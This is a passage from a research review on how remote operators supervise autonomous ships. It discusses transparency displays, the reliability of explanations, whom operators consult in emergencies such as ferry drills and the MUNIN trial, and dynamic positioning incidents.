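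The two set-ups are so similar that both accounts probably describe the same sessions. If so, the Storfjorden officers were still students, and their comments on the display do not come from a separate group.

### What the ship has detected and how sure it is

After the eight scenarios, the students answered a questionnaire on scales from 0 to 100. Their average score was 59 for how easily they understood how the system reached its suggestions, but only 40 for their understanding of how it built its picture of the surroundings. All seven wanted to know more about that picture, and three asked for the display to mark which ships the system had taken into account.

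Information about what the system has detected matters most when the ship keeps its course, because the system may have either assessed the water as safe or missed something in it. A turn at least suggests that the system has detected something.

Operators may also need to know what is wrong with the ship itself. Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022), in *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, studied how people accept or reject an autonomous ship's behaviour during failures. Eight operators from the Swedish agencies responsible for vessel traffic services and road ferries each worked through three to five of ten simulated scenarios, which involved broken components, unexpected conditions around the ship, or both. The operators thought aloud while the researchers questioned them and supplied missing information on request. The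 sessions felt unhurried, and the researchers did not score the outcomes, so the study shows what kinds of mistake people make but not how often they make them.

In one scenario, component failures made it hard for the ship to pass through a narrow strait. An operator dismissed the warning without realising that anything had broken, then checked the ship's new route and thought it looked correct. The operator noticed that the route ended at a different destination, but assumed the ship could correct this later. Nothing on the chart suggested to the operator that the ship might be unable to follow the route. A message such as "reduced steering, may not hold this route" would have shown why the fault mattered to the decision.

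Another operator missed changes in the sensor data but understood the situation on seeing the camera picture. It showed a boat without AIS, the radio system that broadcasts a ship's identity and position. The operator called the picture "exactly what I want" and accepted the ship's change of course. An operator can check a camera view without relying on the software's interpretation, although cameras are of little use in fog.

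Several operators said that ships meet all the time and that an autonomous ship should handle this by itself. When a ship clearly warned them about such a meeting, they sometimes did not check exactly what the warning was about. Experienced operators may be especially likely not to check, because the scene looks familiar.

A system's certainty may be harder to show than what it has detected. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* includes a sketch in which a planned turn appears as a green line with a certainty index of 98, but the paper does not define the index. It might mean 98% certainty that the software has identified the other ship, that it has chosen the right rule, or that the turn will be safe. An operator who thinks the index measures safety could accept a dangerous turn if it actually measures certainty about the rule.

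An owner could check such a percentage for ordinary crossings by counting how many of 1,000 manoeuvres rated 98% turned out to be safe. No ferry will have enough fires to check it the same way, so for rare hazards it would be more honest to say that the system has little experience of the situation than to show a precise percentage.

Asplund and Ulfvengren argue that operators should also be able to use sources that engineers might exclude from the ship's automation, such as a report from the public about divers, as long as the display shows how certain the information is. An unconfirmed report of divers might justify slowing down but not turning sharply in a crowded channel.

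### What the ship will do and why

In interviews, the students in Madsen and colleagues' study said they could often work out the reason for a manoeuvre from the traffic and the COLREGs, without an explanation. Five of the seven found this much harder when the system was taking more than one ship into account.

The scenario that confused most of the students had two ships approaching from starboard. The suggested route would have taken the students' ship behind the first vessel, then to port to leave more room for the second, but it appeared to turn to port and pass ahead of both. The suggestion was one of the four poor ones, so a student who rejected it would have been right to do so, but might have been reacting to a danger that did not exist. A student who rejected it for that reason would have learned nothing useful for judging a similar route that was safe.

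All seven students asked for a way to fast-forward the situation, so a picture of where all three ships would be in five minutes might have helped more here than a written reason. They also proposed two animations side by side, one of the suggested manoeuvre and one of what would happen if the ship took no action. This comparison would suit an operator deciding whether to veto a manoeuvre, but it would need a third animation showing the operator's alternative, because an operator who rejects a turn usually does something else.

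Four students wanted to know which COLREGs rule the system was applying and how it had determined that the manoeuvre was correct. Naming the rule makes some errors easy to catch. If the screen displays "overtaking" but the camera shows a ship coming head-on, the operator knows that the system has misclassified the encounter.

van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, divide this information into layers that a designer can add one at a time. They warn that showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor. Their radar display builds up as follows:

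1. **Decision.** The ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, its current and next actions, such as a 12-degree turn to starboard, and whether it means to give way.
2. **Analysis.** The ship on a collision course in red, another that matters during the manoeuvre in orange, the type of encounter, and the directions in which the ship is free to move.
3. **Input data.** A label on every object that the system has identified, its type, and the state of the sensors.

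Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* that the layers follow a model of information processing published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000. The model starts with gathering information and ends with action, but the display starts with the decision and works backwards. The researchers argue that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then looks for reasons.

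That order seems sensible for routine traffic, where the system has usually detected everything that matters. It is riskier if the system has missed a swimmer. The decision layer would show a path and the analysis layer would show no threat on it. The operator could discover that the swimmer has no label only by comparing the third layer with the camera image. The operator would also see the ship's plan before forming their own, whereas the Swedish navigators used software to check plans they had already made.

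### Alternatives, time and control

Two of the seven students wanted the system to offer several manoeuvres in order of priority. A ranked list could show how close the manoeuvres are in safety. An operator has less reason to intervene if the ship's first and second choices are almost equally safe.

Porathe's sketch colours possible manoeuvres by whether they comply with the COLREGs. The planned turn is a solid green line, other compliant manoeuvres are dashed green lines, and those that break the rules are yellow or red. The colours are a quick and relevant guide in a crossing encounter, but they could mislead near a burning boat, because a green path may comply with the rules and still pass through the smoke. The COLREGs also allow a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

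Operators may sometimes want to correct the ship's assessment of a situation without choosing a path for it. One of Asplund and Ulfvengren's operators, alerted to a group of kayaks, expected the ship to handle them but thought that a hesitant paddler might turn back after the ship had changed course. The researchers suggest letting the operator pass on such a warning and leaving the ship to respond, which would avoid a takeover while the risk is still low. But the operator would need confirmation that the ship had interpreted the warning correctly and changed its plan, or they might relax too soon.

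Porathe's countdown display is for decisions that operators have one to ten minutes to make. Porathe thinks operators should never face split-second decisions, and that the automation should take full responsibility for those. On that principle, the operator of a ferry half a minute from a burning boat might have no decision to make. The screen would still need to show that the ferry was acting on its own, so that the operator could prepare for what came next.

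As an accident gets closer, the operator has less time to read, so Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend showing less. If a collision is imminent, they would ideally show only the two vessels and any other hazard on their paths. If the ship's assessment of the danger is uncertain and there is more time, the display can add earlier movements, predicted tracks and signals between the vessels. The operators disagreed about how much detail they wanted. One pointed out that someone who takes over a colleague's very bare screen may suddenly need water depths that the colleague knew by heart.

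Several participants in Christensen and colleagues' harbour runs had trouble with the last question in the table, who is in control, because they could not tell whether the automation was steering. Porathe describes a suggested control panel for a small passenger ferry in Trondheim that lists the steps of the crossing and the time until the next one. Its emergency options for helping someone in the water include stopping and holding position, or stopping and drifting with the current. The choice between them could matter a great deal to a swimmer near the thrusters. These labels show the operator what a takeover will do as well as who has control.

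Porathe assumes that the ship always has a plan and carries it out unless the operator overrides it. If the ship loses contact with the shore, its automation makes the final decision. Porathe leaves open whether the automation should also be able to overrule an operator who is asleep, drunk or about to run the ship aground. If designers allow this, the display would have to show when the automation has blocked a command, or the operator could mistake the block for a fault.

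Like Porathe's later display, these proposals are untested, because pandemic restrictions limited the work to desk research.

### Whether an explanation improves the decision

An explanation improves the operator's decisions if it reduces either wrong acceptances or wrong rejections without increasing the other. Experiments have more often measured whether explanations help people understand the system better.

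In the main experiment of van de Merwe's thesis, also published in 2024, 34 navigators supervised an autonomous system's collision avoidance in simulations, with different amounts of information about its reasoning. The amount of information affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. Van de Merwe takes the results as support for showing operators how autonomous systems reason.

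The workload result is encouraging, because one of the main objections to showing navigators more information is that it could overload them. But their workload may have stayed steady because they ignored information they had no time for, as some participants in the harbour runs ignored the text. Recording where navigators looked would show whether this happened.

The thesis experiment also varied how complex the traffic was. The researchers prepared 70 situations for it and classed traffic as "complex" when obstacles limited the ship's own manoeuvres. In each situation, the ship was in direct conflict with at most one other vessel. The students in Madsen and colleagues' study had most trouble when several ships influenced a single manoeuvre, so results from these 70 situations may not apply to such traffic.

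Van de Merwe and colleagues planned to have navigators assess how understandable the situations were. In an earlier workshop, two navigators had reviewed the displays by describing how they thought the system would solve each conflict. The researchers did not want to know how the navigators would solve it themselves. Both tasks are suitable for testing whether a display is clear, but a navigator could do well at them by correctly reporting what the ship was about to do, without noticing that the manoeuvre was a poor choice.

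In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested a set of transparency layers, which used labels, diagrams and simulations, with nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. Participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee what would happen next, which fits the earlier students' wish for a fast-forward function. But the layers did not improve situation awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decisions.

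Under a veto arrangement, an operator who does nothing accepts the ship's plan. This is good if the display has helped the operator see that the plan is safe, but bad if the operator has watched a simulation instead of checking the water. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to compare how often operators do nothing when the manoeuvre is safe and when it is unsafe.

Results from other industries are also mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed crews in nuclear-plant simulators. Making the automation of individual components transparent appeared to help. The benefit did not recur in the third experiment, where automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays. An autonomous ship that detects a hazard, chooses a path and follows it is more like the automation in the third experiment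 than in the other two.

#### The cost of reading

Even a correct explanation takes time to read. The model on Christensen and colleagues' research vessel could write explanations of up to 45 words. At an assumed four words a second, an operator needs about 11 seconds to read that many, during which a ship at 10 knots covers 58 metres. Those 11 seconds are almost a quarter of the 49 seconds available in the earlier example of a ship heading for a barge, and more than a third of the time available to a ferry half a minute from a burning boat.

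An operator who is reading text is not watching the water. Highlighting an object on the camera picture would give some of the same information while the operator keeps watching. Text is better for facts that a picture cannot show, such as a failed thruster, or for the minutes before a decision becomes urgent.

#### When a good reason supports a bad manoeuvre

An explanation helps an operator reject unsafe manoeuvres only if it differs between safe and unsafe ones. Suppose that the ship in the earlier invented example, which makes 50 unsafe manoeuvres in 1,000, has a screen that says "path clear" for 855 of the 950 safe manoeuvres and for 40 of the 50 unsafe ones. Among the manoeuvres with this message, the share that is unsafe is

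$$\frac{40}{855 + 40} \approx 4.5\%$$

Without any message, the operator would have put the risk at 5%. The message gives them almost no information, but it may make them feel much safer. If the software instead gave the message for only 10 of the unsafe manoeuvres, the risk would fall to about 1.2% when the message appeared and rise to about 30% when it did not. The operator would then have a good reason to look closely whenever the message was missing.

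An operator cannot judge the value of an explanation by how sensible it sounds, because the wording can be identical whether or not the system has detected the hazard. Christensen and colleagues' models, for example, sometimes produced sensible advice for scenes in which they had missed the hazard.

The ratings that Madsen and colleagues publish give a hint that people confuse how well they understand a system with how accurate it is. Students who found the system's reasoning easier to understand also rated the system as more accurate (a correlation of about 0.89), although all seven had judged the same eight suggestions, half of them poor. The three who scored their understanding above 70 rated its accuracy between 74 and 88, while the student who scored their understanding at 21 rated its accuracy at 20. One student rated the system 98% reliable but rated their understanding of how it perceived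 its surroundings at 11%.

Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, and a student who liked the system might have rated it highly on everything. But the pattern fits the idea that feeling a system makes sense encourages people to believe it is right. In the Storfjorden experiment, ratings of understanding had no clear link with how often the officers made the right decision.

In signal detection terms, such an explanation makes the operator less ready to reject any manoeuvre, good or bad. To improve sensitivity, the operator's ability to tell good manoeuvres from bad ones, an explanation has to include something the operator can check. An operator told "two boats detected, no people" knows to look for people, while one told "path clear" has little to check.

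#### How much of the advice has been tested

Most published work on transparency proposes or discusses designs. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated vessels. Studies of interfaces, remote operation, safety validation or regulation could all qualify, so the total gives little indication of how many experiments tested an explanation on people. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) searched all safety-critical fields for controlled experiments on transparency and found 17. The two searches used different criteria and periods, but the contrast suggests that advice about ships has grown faster than the evidence for it.

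In *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, Madsen and Kim (2024) sort research on collision avoidance into strategies, visualisation and technology. All three categories cover ways of providing transparency rather than measures of its effects. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) develops design and training principles from interviews with operators of uncrewed vessels, and predicts the errors that a control-room design could cause during an environmental survey. The thesis lists decision support for operating several uncrewed vessels as future work. An experiment could start from Lynch's principles on handling system faults.

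Zhang and colleagues propose a display that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. This might prevent overload, but it adds another automated judgement that can be wrong. If the software classifies an operator who is frozen with uncertainty as calm, it may remove information the operator needs.

### What researchers have measured in emergencies

There is little evidence from emergencies other than possible collisions. Asplund and Ulfvengren's operators dealt with failed components and hazards such as divers, but in long conversations without genuine time pressure. The harbour runs included a diver flag and a moving vessel, but involved only five people, all of whom knew that they would take control. The experiments by Madsen and colleagues and by van de Merwe concern traffic, and the 70 situations prepared for van de Merwe's experiment leave out bad weather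 and technical failures.

Some of the findings from traffic should apply to other emergencies better than the rest. An operator needs to know who is steering in any emergency, and a ship can display a countdown to a fire as well as to a collision. But naming the COLREGs rule will explain little about a turn away from smoke. A fast-forward function has to predict how the hazard will develop, which is harder for a fire that can spread or a swimmer who can change direction than for a cargo ship. An operator who watches a smooth simulation of the ferry passing the boat may not realise that the software has left out the wind.

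The advice to show less as danger approaches also depends on the ship identifying the danger correctly. Asplund and Ulfvengren point out that if an autonomous ship cannot reach a safe state, its engineers have overlooked the hazard or misunderstood its consequences. Those engineers can hardly decide in advance which facts the operator will need, and a display that shows only the nearest hazard may leave out the one actually endangering the ship.

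They also suggest marking critical areas and their known hazards on the chart, to help operators who monitor ships in waters they do not know well. These markings would not rely on the ship's diagnosis. In one such area, Swedish traffic operators already try to stop ships from meeting, especially in fog. An operator who saw this noted on the chart would have a reason to question a plan to meet another ship there, even if the autonomous ship had raised no alert.

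## Interviews and emergency exercises on whom operators consult

An operator ashore who can't tell from the screen whether a boat is on fire can ask other people. A passenger on the ferry may smell burning plastic, the skipper of a passing launch may see flames on the boat's far side, and an engineer may know whether the ferry can still turn away with one thruster not working. But each call takes time, and the ferry keeps moving while the operator talks.

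One set of interviews and three small exercises give some idea of whom operators consult. None measured whether consulting someone helped operators judge whether to accept or reject a ship's manoeuvre, so they are mainly useful for showing what people did and where it went wrong.

### What operators check before they ask anyone

Lynch interviewed 11 people. Seven had operated uncrewed vessels, and the other four knew about their development, trials or certification. Six operators had 180 to 600 hours of experience, and the seventh reported 50,000, which would take 25 years of full-time work.

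Participants imagined supervising an uncrewed vessel that was surveying a stretch of coast in parallel lines. Lynch asked what they would look at, what they would do, what they already knew that might help, and whether they would communicate with anyone. The survey was routine, so the interviews cover emergencies only where participants brought them up.

Lynch sorted the answers by subject, which produced 956 references. Displays were the most common subject, with 105 references. Talking to people and receiving information from them together accounted for 99, or about a tenth. Participants mentioned calling other vessels and a foreign coastguard by radio, and one thought an engine fault might need someone with more technical skill than the operator.

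Asked about trust in the same interviews, participants again talked most about displays (83 references), followed by monitoring the system (80) and the condition of the technology (75), such as the accuracy of satellite positions. Communicating with others came last of 28 subjects. But the trust questions never asked about other people, whereas one of the general questions did, so the low ranking does not show that operators see no use in a second opinion. Small differences between the counts also mean little, since two raters who coded a sample of the trust answers agreed on only 66% of them before discussing their differences.

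One participant described taking a vessel through an anchorage where the cameras were "useless", and said they had never been so stressed at work. Another said that satellite positions in parts of the eastern Mediterranean could be off by up to a mile, and described checking the echo sounder against the charted depth to see whether something was wrong. A third had kept well away from yachts off Dominica because nobody knew how they would react to an autonomous vessel. In these accounts, none of the three mentioned asking anyone first.

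It makes sense for operators to consult the ship's own system first, because it responds fastest and is the only source for what the software has detected and what it will do next. But its response will leave out anything the software has missed. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* proposes running a copy of the ship's AI ashore, though the copy would probably miss the same things. The echo sounder is a better check on a satellite position because it measures water depth without using the satellite signal.

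A colleague in the control room can also tell an operator how this particular ship has behaved before. One operator told Lynch that people who had been in the job for a year could pass on many things they had worked out for themselves. A colleague who knows that the ferry always swings wide in a west wind can stop a newcomer from mistaking the swing for a fault.

Colleagues can also pass on bad habits. Another participant warned that crews get used to an alarm that is always on and stop checking whether anything is wrong. Being told "it always does that" is useful when the ship makes a harmless swing, but dangerous when a temperature alarm is on and the engine really is overheating. Some colleagues also have priorities other than safety. During a survey, a surveyor may be "in your ear" asking for better data, which could make the operator slower to stop a doubtful manoeuvre.

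Lynch based several recommendations on these answers, but the interviews did not test them. They include giving operators several independent sources for the positions of the ship and nearby vessels, training them on different kinds of failure, and keeping logbooks and handover notes of past faults. A logbook would let operators use a colleague's experience while that colleague is asleep.

### Calling the engineer and the captain

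In the control room that the MUNIN project designed for uncrewed cargo ships, an operator who needed help asked a supervisor, who brought in the engineer or the captain. In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) tried out this arrangement over two days with four master mariners and a ship's engineer. The mariners took turns as operator and captain, and a project member played the supervisor.

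| Role | Job in the control room | What this person could add |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Watches six ships and investigates alarms | What the ship was doing when the alarm came |
| **Supervisor** | Shares out the work and calls in help | Who is free, and which other ships need attention |
| **Engineer** | Advises on machinery | Whether a fault limits what the ship can do next |
| **Captain** | Makes the final decision and is to be legally responsible | Long experience of handling ships in trouble |

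Each simulated ship had a dashboard of nine panels with coloured flags. Yellow meant that something needed the operator's attention, and red meant a critical situation that the ship could not correct by itself. The five scenarios were two engine faults, a storm in which the route-planning software failed, an encounter with a ship that broke the COLREGs, and a passage through a channel to meet a crew who would take over on board.

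When an engine failed, the operator soon realised that he lacked the technical knowledge and asked for the engineer. In an encounter with another ship, the operator thought he could cope and put off asking for help. "I called the captain late", he said afterwards. The captain had to make the final decision after learning about the situation from the operator and the shared screens. Man and colleagues describe the captain as the weakest link in the team's awareness, although he had the most authority.

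Only one operator faced the collision scenario, so his delay may have been due to his temperament. But it makes sense that a navigator would ask for help sooner with an engine than with a crossing ship, because people can often tell when they know nothing about a subject but find it harder to notice that they have misjudged something they are good at. The two Storfjorden officers who passed uncomfortably close to another vessel without noticing would have seen no reason to consult anyone.

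The control room's rules did not state when an operator had to ask for help. A rule based on the situation, such as calling the captain for every red flag involving another ship, would work even when the operator was wrongly confident. It would also bring in the captain for many cases the operator could have settled alone, and a captain responsible for dozens of ships might be busy when the serious call came.

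Going through the supervisor adds delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator needs 20 seconds to explain the problem to the supervisor, the supervisor needs 20 to reach the captain, and the captain needs 30 to understand it. In those 70 seconds, a ship at 10 knots travels 360 metres. In the earlier example of the ship heading for a barge, the operator had 49 seconds to start a turn. A direct line to the captain would save 40 seconds but leave only 19 for the operator to notice the alarm and the captain to decide.

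Consulting an engineer is worth the delay when the ship's plan depends on equipment that may have failed. An engineer could have warned the Swedish operator who approved the route through the narrow strait that the ship might not be able to follow it. MacKinnon, Man and colleagues warn in *Command and Control of Unmanned Vessels* that when a system whose workings are hard to see suddenly fails, an overloaded operator may not be able to diagnose the failure in time to recover.

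In the MUNIN trial, parts of the software were unfinished and malfunctioned, and participants had only a few hours to get used to it. The researchers did not compare the arrangement with another, so nobody knows whether a direct call to the captain would have worked better. They recommend earlier alarms that show how a situation is developing, along with more video and sound from the ship. They also ask whether a control room should copy the hierarchy of a ship's bridge, where the captain can look out of the window on arrival.

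### People on board

Bram, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*, ran drills on *Estelle*, an automated ferry that carries up to 24 passengers along a 700-metre canal route in Stockholm. Three mariners from the ferry's operating company took part, and a floating life vest stood in for the person overboard. In two drills, one mariner was alone in charge of the ferry and kept in touch with a safety officer ashore by phone. In a third, one mariner worked on deck while another simulated a remote operator, steering from the ferry's bridge with the windows covered and using cameras, a chart and the thruster controls.

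The remote operator struggled to find the vest on the cameras. The ferry's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, did not detect it either, although participants said it could pick up birds and canoeists. So the mariner on deck began calling out the vest's position, such as 120 degrees to starboard and 15 metres away. The two of them worked this out during the drill, though no procedure required it, and it gave the remote operator information that no instrument on the ferry could supply.

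Even so, the vest drifted and several attempts to reach it failed. The mariner on deck also had to prepare the rescue sling, and sometimes lost sight of the vest while doing so. Steering by a position that is ten seconds old may be worse than having no position, so the person who keeps watch for the operator should ideally have no other job.

In the drills with one mariner in charge, the mariners used the shore contact differently, describing each step aloud as they did it, again without being told to. They said this helped them follow the procedure and would let the person ashore point out anything they missed. Describing the steps takes almost no time because the mariner keeps working while talking. One phone fell out of a chest pocket into the water during a call.

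The drills also showed how automation can do the wrong thing while working as designed. One mariner brought the ferry close to the vest, switched on the function that holds the ferry in position, and walked to the rail without cutting power to the thrusters. The automation restarted them to keep the ferry in place, and the wash pushed the vest away. Someone at the rail could see the problem at once, but an operator ashore might have seen only a ferry holding its position as intended, and left it alone. Participants said afterwards that they would rather steer by hand in such an incident.

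Bram and colleagues conclude that a remote operator could take over steering from the person on board if cameras and controls improve. They also recommend more robust communication than a single mobile phone. Three mariners and one drill with a remote operator are not enough to show that two people would rescue somebody faster than one. That operator was also on the ferry's covered bridge and could feel it move, which an operator ashore could not.

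### When only passengers are left

A second exercise on *Estelle* took away the crew. In the exercise that Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, describe, one remote operator acted as the ferry's master, again from behind covered windows. Three members of the Stockholm Fire Department came to the rescue, and three researchers played the passengers. Everyone knew the scenarios beforehand. The emergencies followed one another:

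1. A dummy fell overboard. The operator raised the alarm and held the ferry nearby, a passenger threw a lifebuoy, and the fire crew recovered the dummy.
2. A simulated battery fire filled the passenger deck with smoke. The operator guided the passengers onto the rescue boat.
3. The operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards an object. The operator dropped the anchor remotely, and the fire crew towed the ferry and tried to steer it to the dock.

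Passengers can tell the operator things a camera may miss, such as whether someone is still in the cabin or which way the person in the water is drifting. The fire crew particularly valued having someone on board who kept pointing at the person overboard. Participants also thought that passengers could count heads, because without a passenger list rescuers may not know whether divers should keep searching.

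Passengers' answers can be ambiguous because *Estelle* looks much the same at both ends. "He's off the front on the left" could mean either of two opposite places. The fire crew suggested clear markings that everyone could refer to. The operator could also ask about a fixed object, such as the bridge cabin, which stands on one side only. The exercise probably made passengers look more helpful than they would be in a real emergency, because the researchers playing them expected a smoke machine and would answer more calmly than people who think their friend is drowning.

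The operator was talking to the rescue services and the passengers while monitoring the ferry and the radio channel, and said afterwards that there were "too many external links" at the busiest moments. This is a problem for decisions as well as comfort, because a frightened passenger may keep the operator on the line just as the ferry begins a bad turn. The operator suggested recorded first messages for passengers and a separate safety centre, shared by many ferries, to answer their general questions. Neither idea was tried in the exercise.

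The operator found the makeshift control room much calmer than safety drills on board, and thought the distance could help people think clearly. He also saw a risk that working there would feel like a video game. An operator who feels no urgency may be slow to ask for help, even when many people are available.

Some of the operator's success depended on equipment that *Estelle* does not have. In the exercise, the operator could put out the fire remotely, but somebody on board has to activate the real system, so in a real fire the operator might have to talk a passenger through it. The researchers also assumed that the operator could still drop the anchor after losing control of the ferry. Without that link to the anchor, the operator could not have changed the ferry's drift, whether they accepted or rejected it.

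### Nearby ships and traffic services

The crew of a nearby ship can see the hazard from another angle, and only they know what they intend to do. In ordinary traffic, people often guess other ships' intentions wrong, as the navigators in the Swedish simulator experiment did. A short radio call could prevent many of these mistakes. For example, a supervisor who knows that a tug is about to stop can judge the ferry's turn much better.

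Not everyone will answer a radio call. One of Lynch's participants described fishermen in canoes who carried neither AIS nor radar reflectors and were barely visible among the waves, and they may well have no radio. Crews who do answer may be unsure whom they are talking to. Hodne and colleagues (2024) found less trust in a radio voice interface than in a human officer. If crews near an autonomous ship share that distrust, they may hesitate to rely on its software's radio messages. A remote operator who speaks to them directly could get a better response, but this would take up time that the voice interface was meant to save.

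Vessel traffic services monitor shipping in busy waters from shore, using radar and AIS, and talk to ships by radio. They can tell an operator about vessels beyond the range of the ferry's cameras and about local habits that the ferry's software may not include. The Swedish traffic operators who try to keep ships from meeting in one difficult area have this kind of knowledge. Traffic services are less likely to know whether a small moored boat is on fire, and they may not know the boat is there if it has no AIS and gives a weak radar echo.

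It is reasonable to guess that a traffic service would help in an emergency, but none of the exercises included one. One of Lynch's participants described a simpler way to get part of the same information. Before anything goes wrong, an operator can check the port's list of ship movements and confirm that each expected vessel has appeared.

### Rescue services

The Stockholm fire crew estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes to reach the ferry, or up to 45 if units were busy. The ferry will have made its first move long before then, so the crew wanted it to do what it could for a person in the water immediately, by staying close, keeping them in view and putting out a lifebuoy.

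During the first minutes, rescuers ask the operator most of the questions. They want to know the ferry's position, type and weight, how many people are on board and how well it can manoeuvre. They are also talking to one another and to other services on the way, and told the researchers that they may not be able to take in much detail. This is probably a bad time for an operator to call them for advice on whether to stop a turn.

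Later, only the rescuers know how they intend to carry out the rescue. A ferry that holds its position ten metres from a swimmer may be doing the right thing until divers enter the water, when its thrusters become a danger to them. In the exercise, *Estelle* stayed about 50 metres from the rescue area. The operator's decision to accept a manoeuvre can become wrong even if the ferry does nothing different, and the rescuers may be the first to notice.

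The rescuers in turn depended on the operator's knowledge of the ferry. "We are not mariners to a 100 percent", one said, adding that some colleagues might be uncomfortable using an unfamiliar computer screen, even with instructions. The fire crew suggested a simple panel with a few buttons for critical actions, identical on every autonomous ferry. Costa and colleagues support this and recommend clear rules on who commands the ferry once rescuers are on board. They also recommend sending bystanders' video to a command centre first, so that the crew in the boat receive only short updates. The centre could also filter information for the remote operator.

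### When asking helps and when it uses up the time

An answer is useful only if the operator still has time to act on it. In the barge example, an operator who needs 20 of the 49 seconds to notice, understand and decide has 29 left for a call. That is enough to ask someone on deck what they can see, but hardly enough to brief a captain, judging by the times captains gave Wróbel and colleagues. The 20-second limit in Veitch and colleagues' experiment would have ruled out almost any conversation.

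The cost of a late answer depends on what happens if the operator says nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ferry will turn in 30 seconds unless the operator vetoes it. The operator thinks there is a 70% chance that the turn is unsafe. A deckhand who can see the water gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the turn is safe or not. If the operator vetoes the turn at once, there is a 30% chance that this is a mistake. If the operator asks and waits, and $s$ is the chance that the answer comes in time, the chance of a mistake is

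$$0.1s + 0.7(1 - s)$$

This is lower than 30% only if $s$ is more than two-thirds. If $s$ is less than two-thirds, the operator should veto the turn without asking.

An operator who thinks the turn is probably safe risks less by waiting, because the ferry will turn if it gets no answer. If the ferry needs approval before it turns, waiting is riskier for this operator and less risky for one who wants to reject the turn.

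The operator in the example could also decide beforehand to veto the turn if no answer has come when five seconds remain. The operator then loses very little by waiting, and even an unreliable deckhand is worth asking. But the operator needs discipline and a clear view of the countdown while talking. The MUNIN operator who called the captain late had meant to solve the problem himself, and probably did not notice how much time that was taking.

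Operators can sometimes act first and consult others afterwards. The remote operator on *Estelle* held the ferry near the dummy and let the rescue services take over the search. Stopping or slowing down is a good first step when it is safe, because the operator can still choose another manoeuvre later. It is not safe when, for example, smoke is drifting towards the ferry.

Whom an operator should ask depends on what the operator is missing. If an operator has an 80% chance of spotting a swimmer on the camera, and a colleague independently has the same chance, both will miss the swimmer only 4% of the time. If the swimmer is outside the camera's frame, more colleagues watching the same screen won't help, but a passenger at the rail might. Someone who has seen only the ship's own explanation is likely to agree with it.

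The wording of the operator's question probably matters as well, although none of these studies tested it. Neisser's account of perception suggests that a passenger who hears "the ferry is turning away from a fire, can you see it?" will look for a fire. Asking "What can you see off the ramp nearest the cabin?" makes it easier for the passenger to report something the operator did not expect, such as a man in the water.

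In most emergencies, someone else should probably handle the calls while the operator watches the ship. During the MUNIN trial, one operator missed an alarm because of other tasks, although colleagues were in the room. The supervisor in that design could make calls but mainly passed on requests. Having the supervisor talk to passengers and rescuers from the first alarm would keep the operator's attention on the manoeuvre, as long as the supervisor interrupted immediately to report anything that made it unsafe.

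## Incidents in which operators had to judge automation

Operators of dynamic positioning systems face real, unannounced emergencies, whereas people in most of the exercises and experiments knew that one was coming. In dynamic positioning, a computer holds a ship in place by controlling its propellers and thrusters, using data from position, wind and motion sensors. When a gangway connects the ship to an offshore installation, any drift can endanger the people crossing.

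### What operators knew when a ship left its position

For *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making* (2021), Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues interviewed 13 operators who had used dynamic positioning for 13 years on average. Each described one or two incidents in which a routine operation suddenly became critical and they prevented an accident. Of the 24 incidents, seven began with environmental conditions, six with human error and 11 with a technical problem, mostly in the positioning or power systems.

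In 19 incidents, the operators realised that there was a problem before the situation became critical, but in only 10 of these did they identify the initiating event in time. In the other nine, they knew that something was wrong but not what had caused it. (Øvergård and colleagues give this figure as 10 in their abstract and nine in their results, but nine fits their other counts.) In the remaining five incidents, the operators did not realise that there was a problem until the situation became critical, but they still recovered.

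An operator can therefore be right to reject the automation's actions without being able to diagnose the fault. In dynamic positioning, it may be enough to see that the ship is not where it should be. An autonomous ferry sets its own course, so a change of course does not show that anything is wrong. If the ferry strays from the path it has announced, its operator can step in without knowing whether a thruster or a sensor has failed. But if it accurately follows a path towards a swimmer, the chart looks normal, and the operator has to look at the water to notice the danger.

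The operators also usually knew what to do instead. In 18 incidents they followed a set procedure, and one operator said of the decision to withdraw, "That is never questioned." Operators need less understanding to reject the automation when the alternative is already settled. A ferry company could likewise agree in advance on a first response for each part of a crossing, such as stopping in the sheltered basin but continuing to the far bank where the current is strong.

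In three other incidents the operators broke the procedure, and in three more they found a more efficient way to recover while still following it. They explained that they had enough power to hold the ship or enough time to act. All 24 incidents in the study ended well because the researchers collected only incidents in which the operator prevented an accident. The study therefore cannot show whether following a procedure works better than breaking it, or how often operators fail.

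Øvergård and colleagues suggest that situation awareness does not always develop in Endsley's order, from perceiving to understanding. However, they counted perception as adequate only if the operator had identified the initiating event, which is close to a diagnosis. They acknowledge that an operator who sees the ship sliding out of position has already perceived something. Their results fit Endsley's order if people see an effect before they know its cause.

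All 13 operators were on board during the incidents they described, so they could feel the ship move and see the installation. Without those cues, an operator ashore might take longer to notice the same drift.

### The Watchkeeper crash

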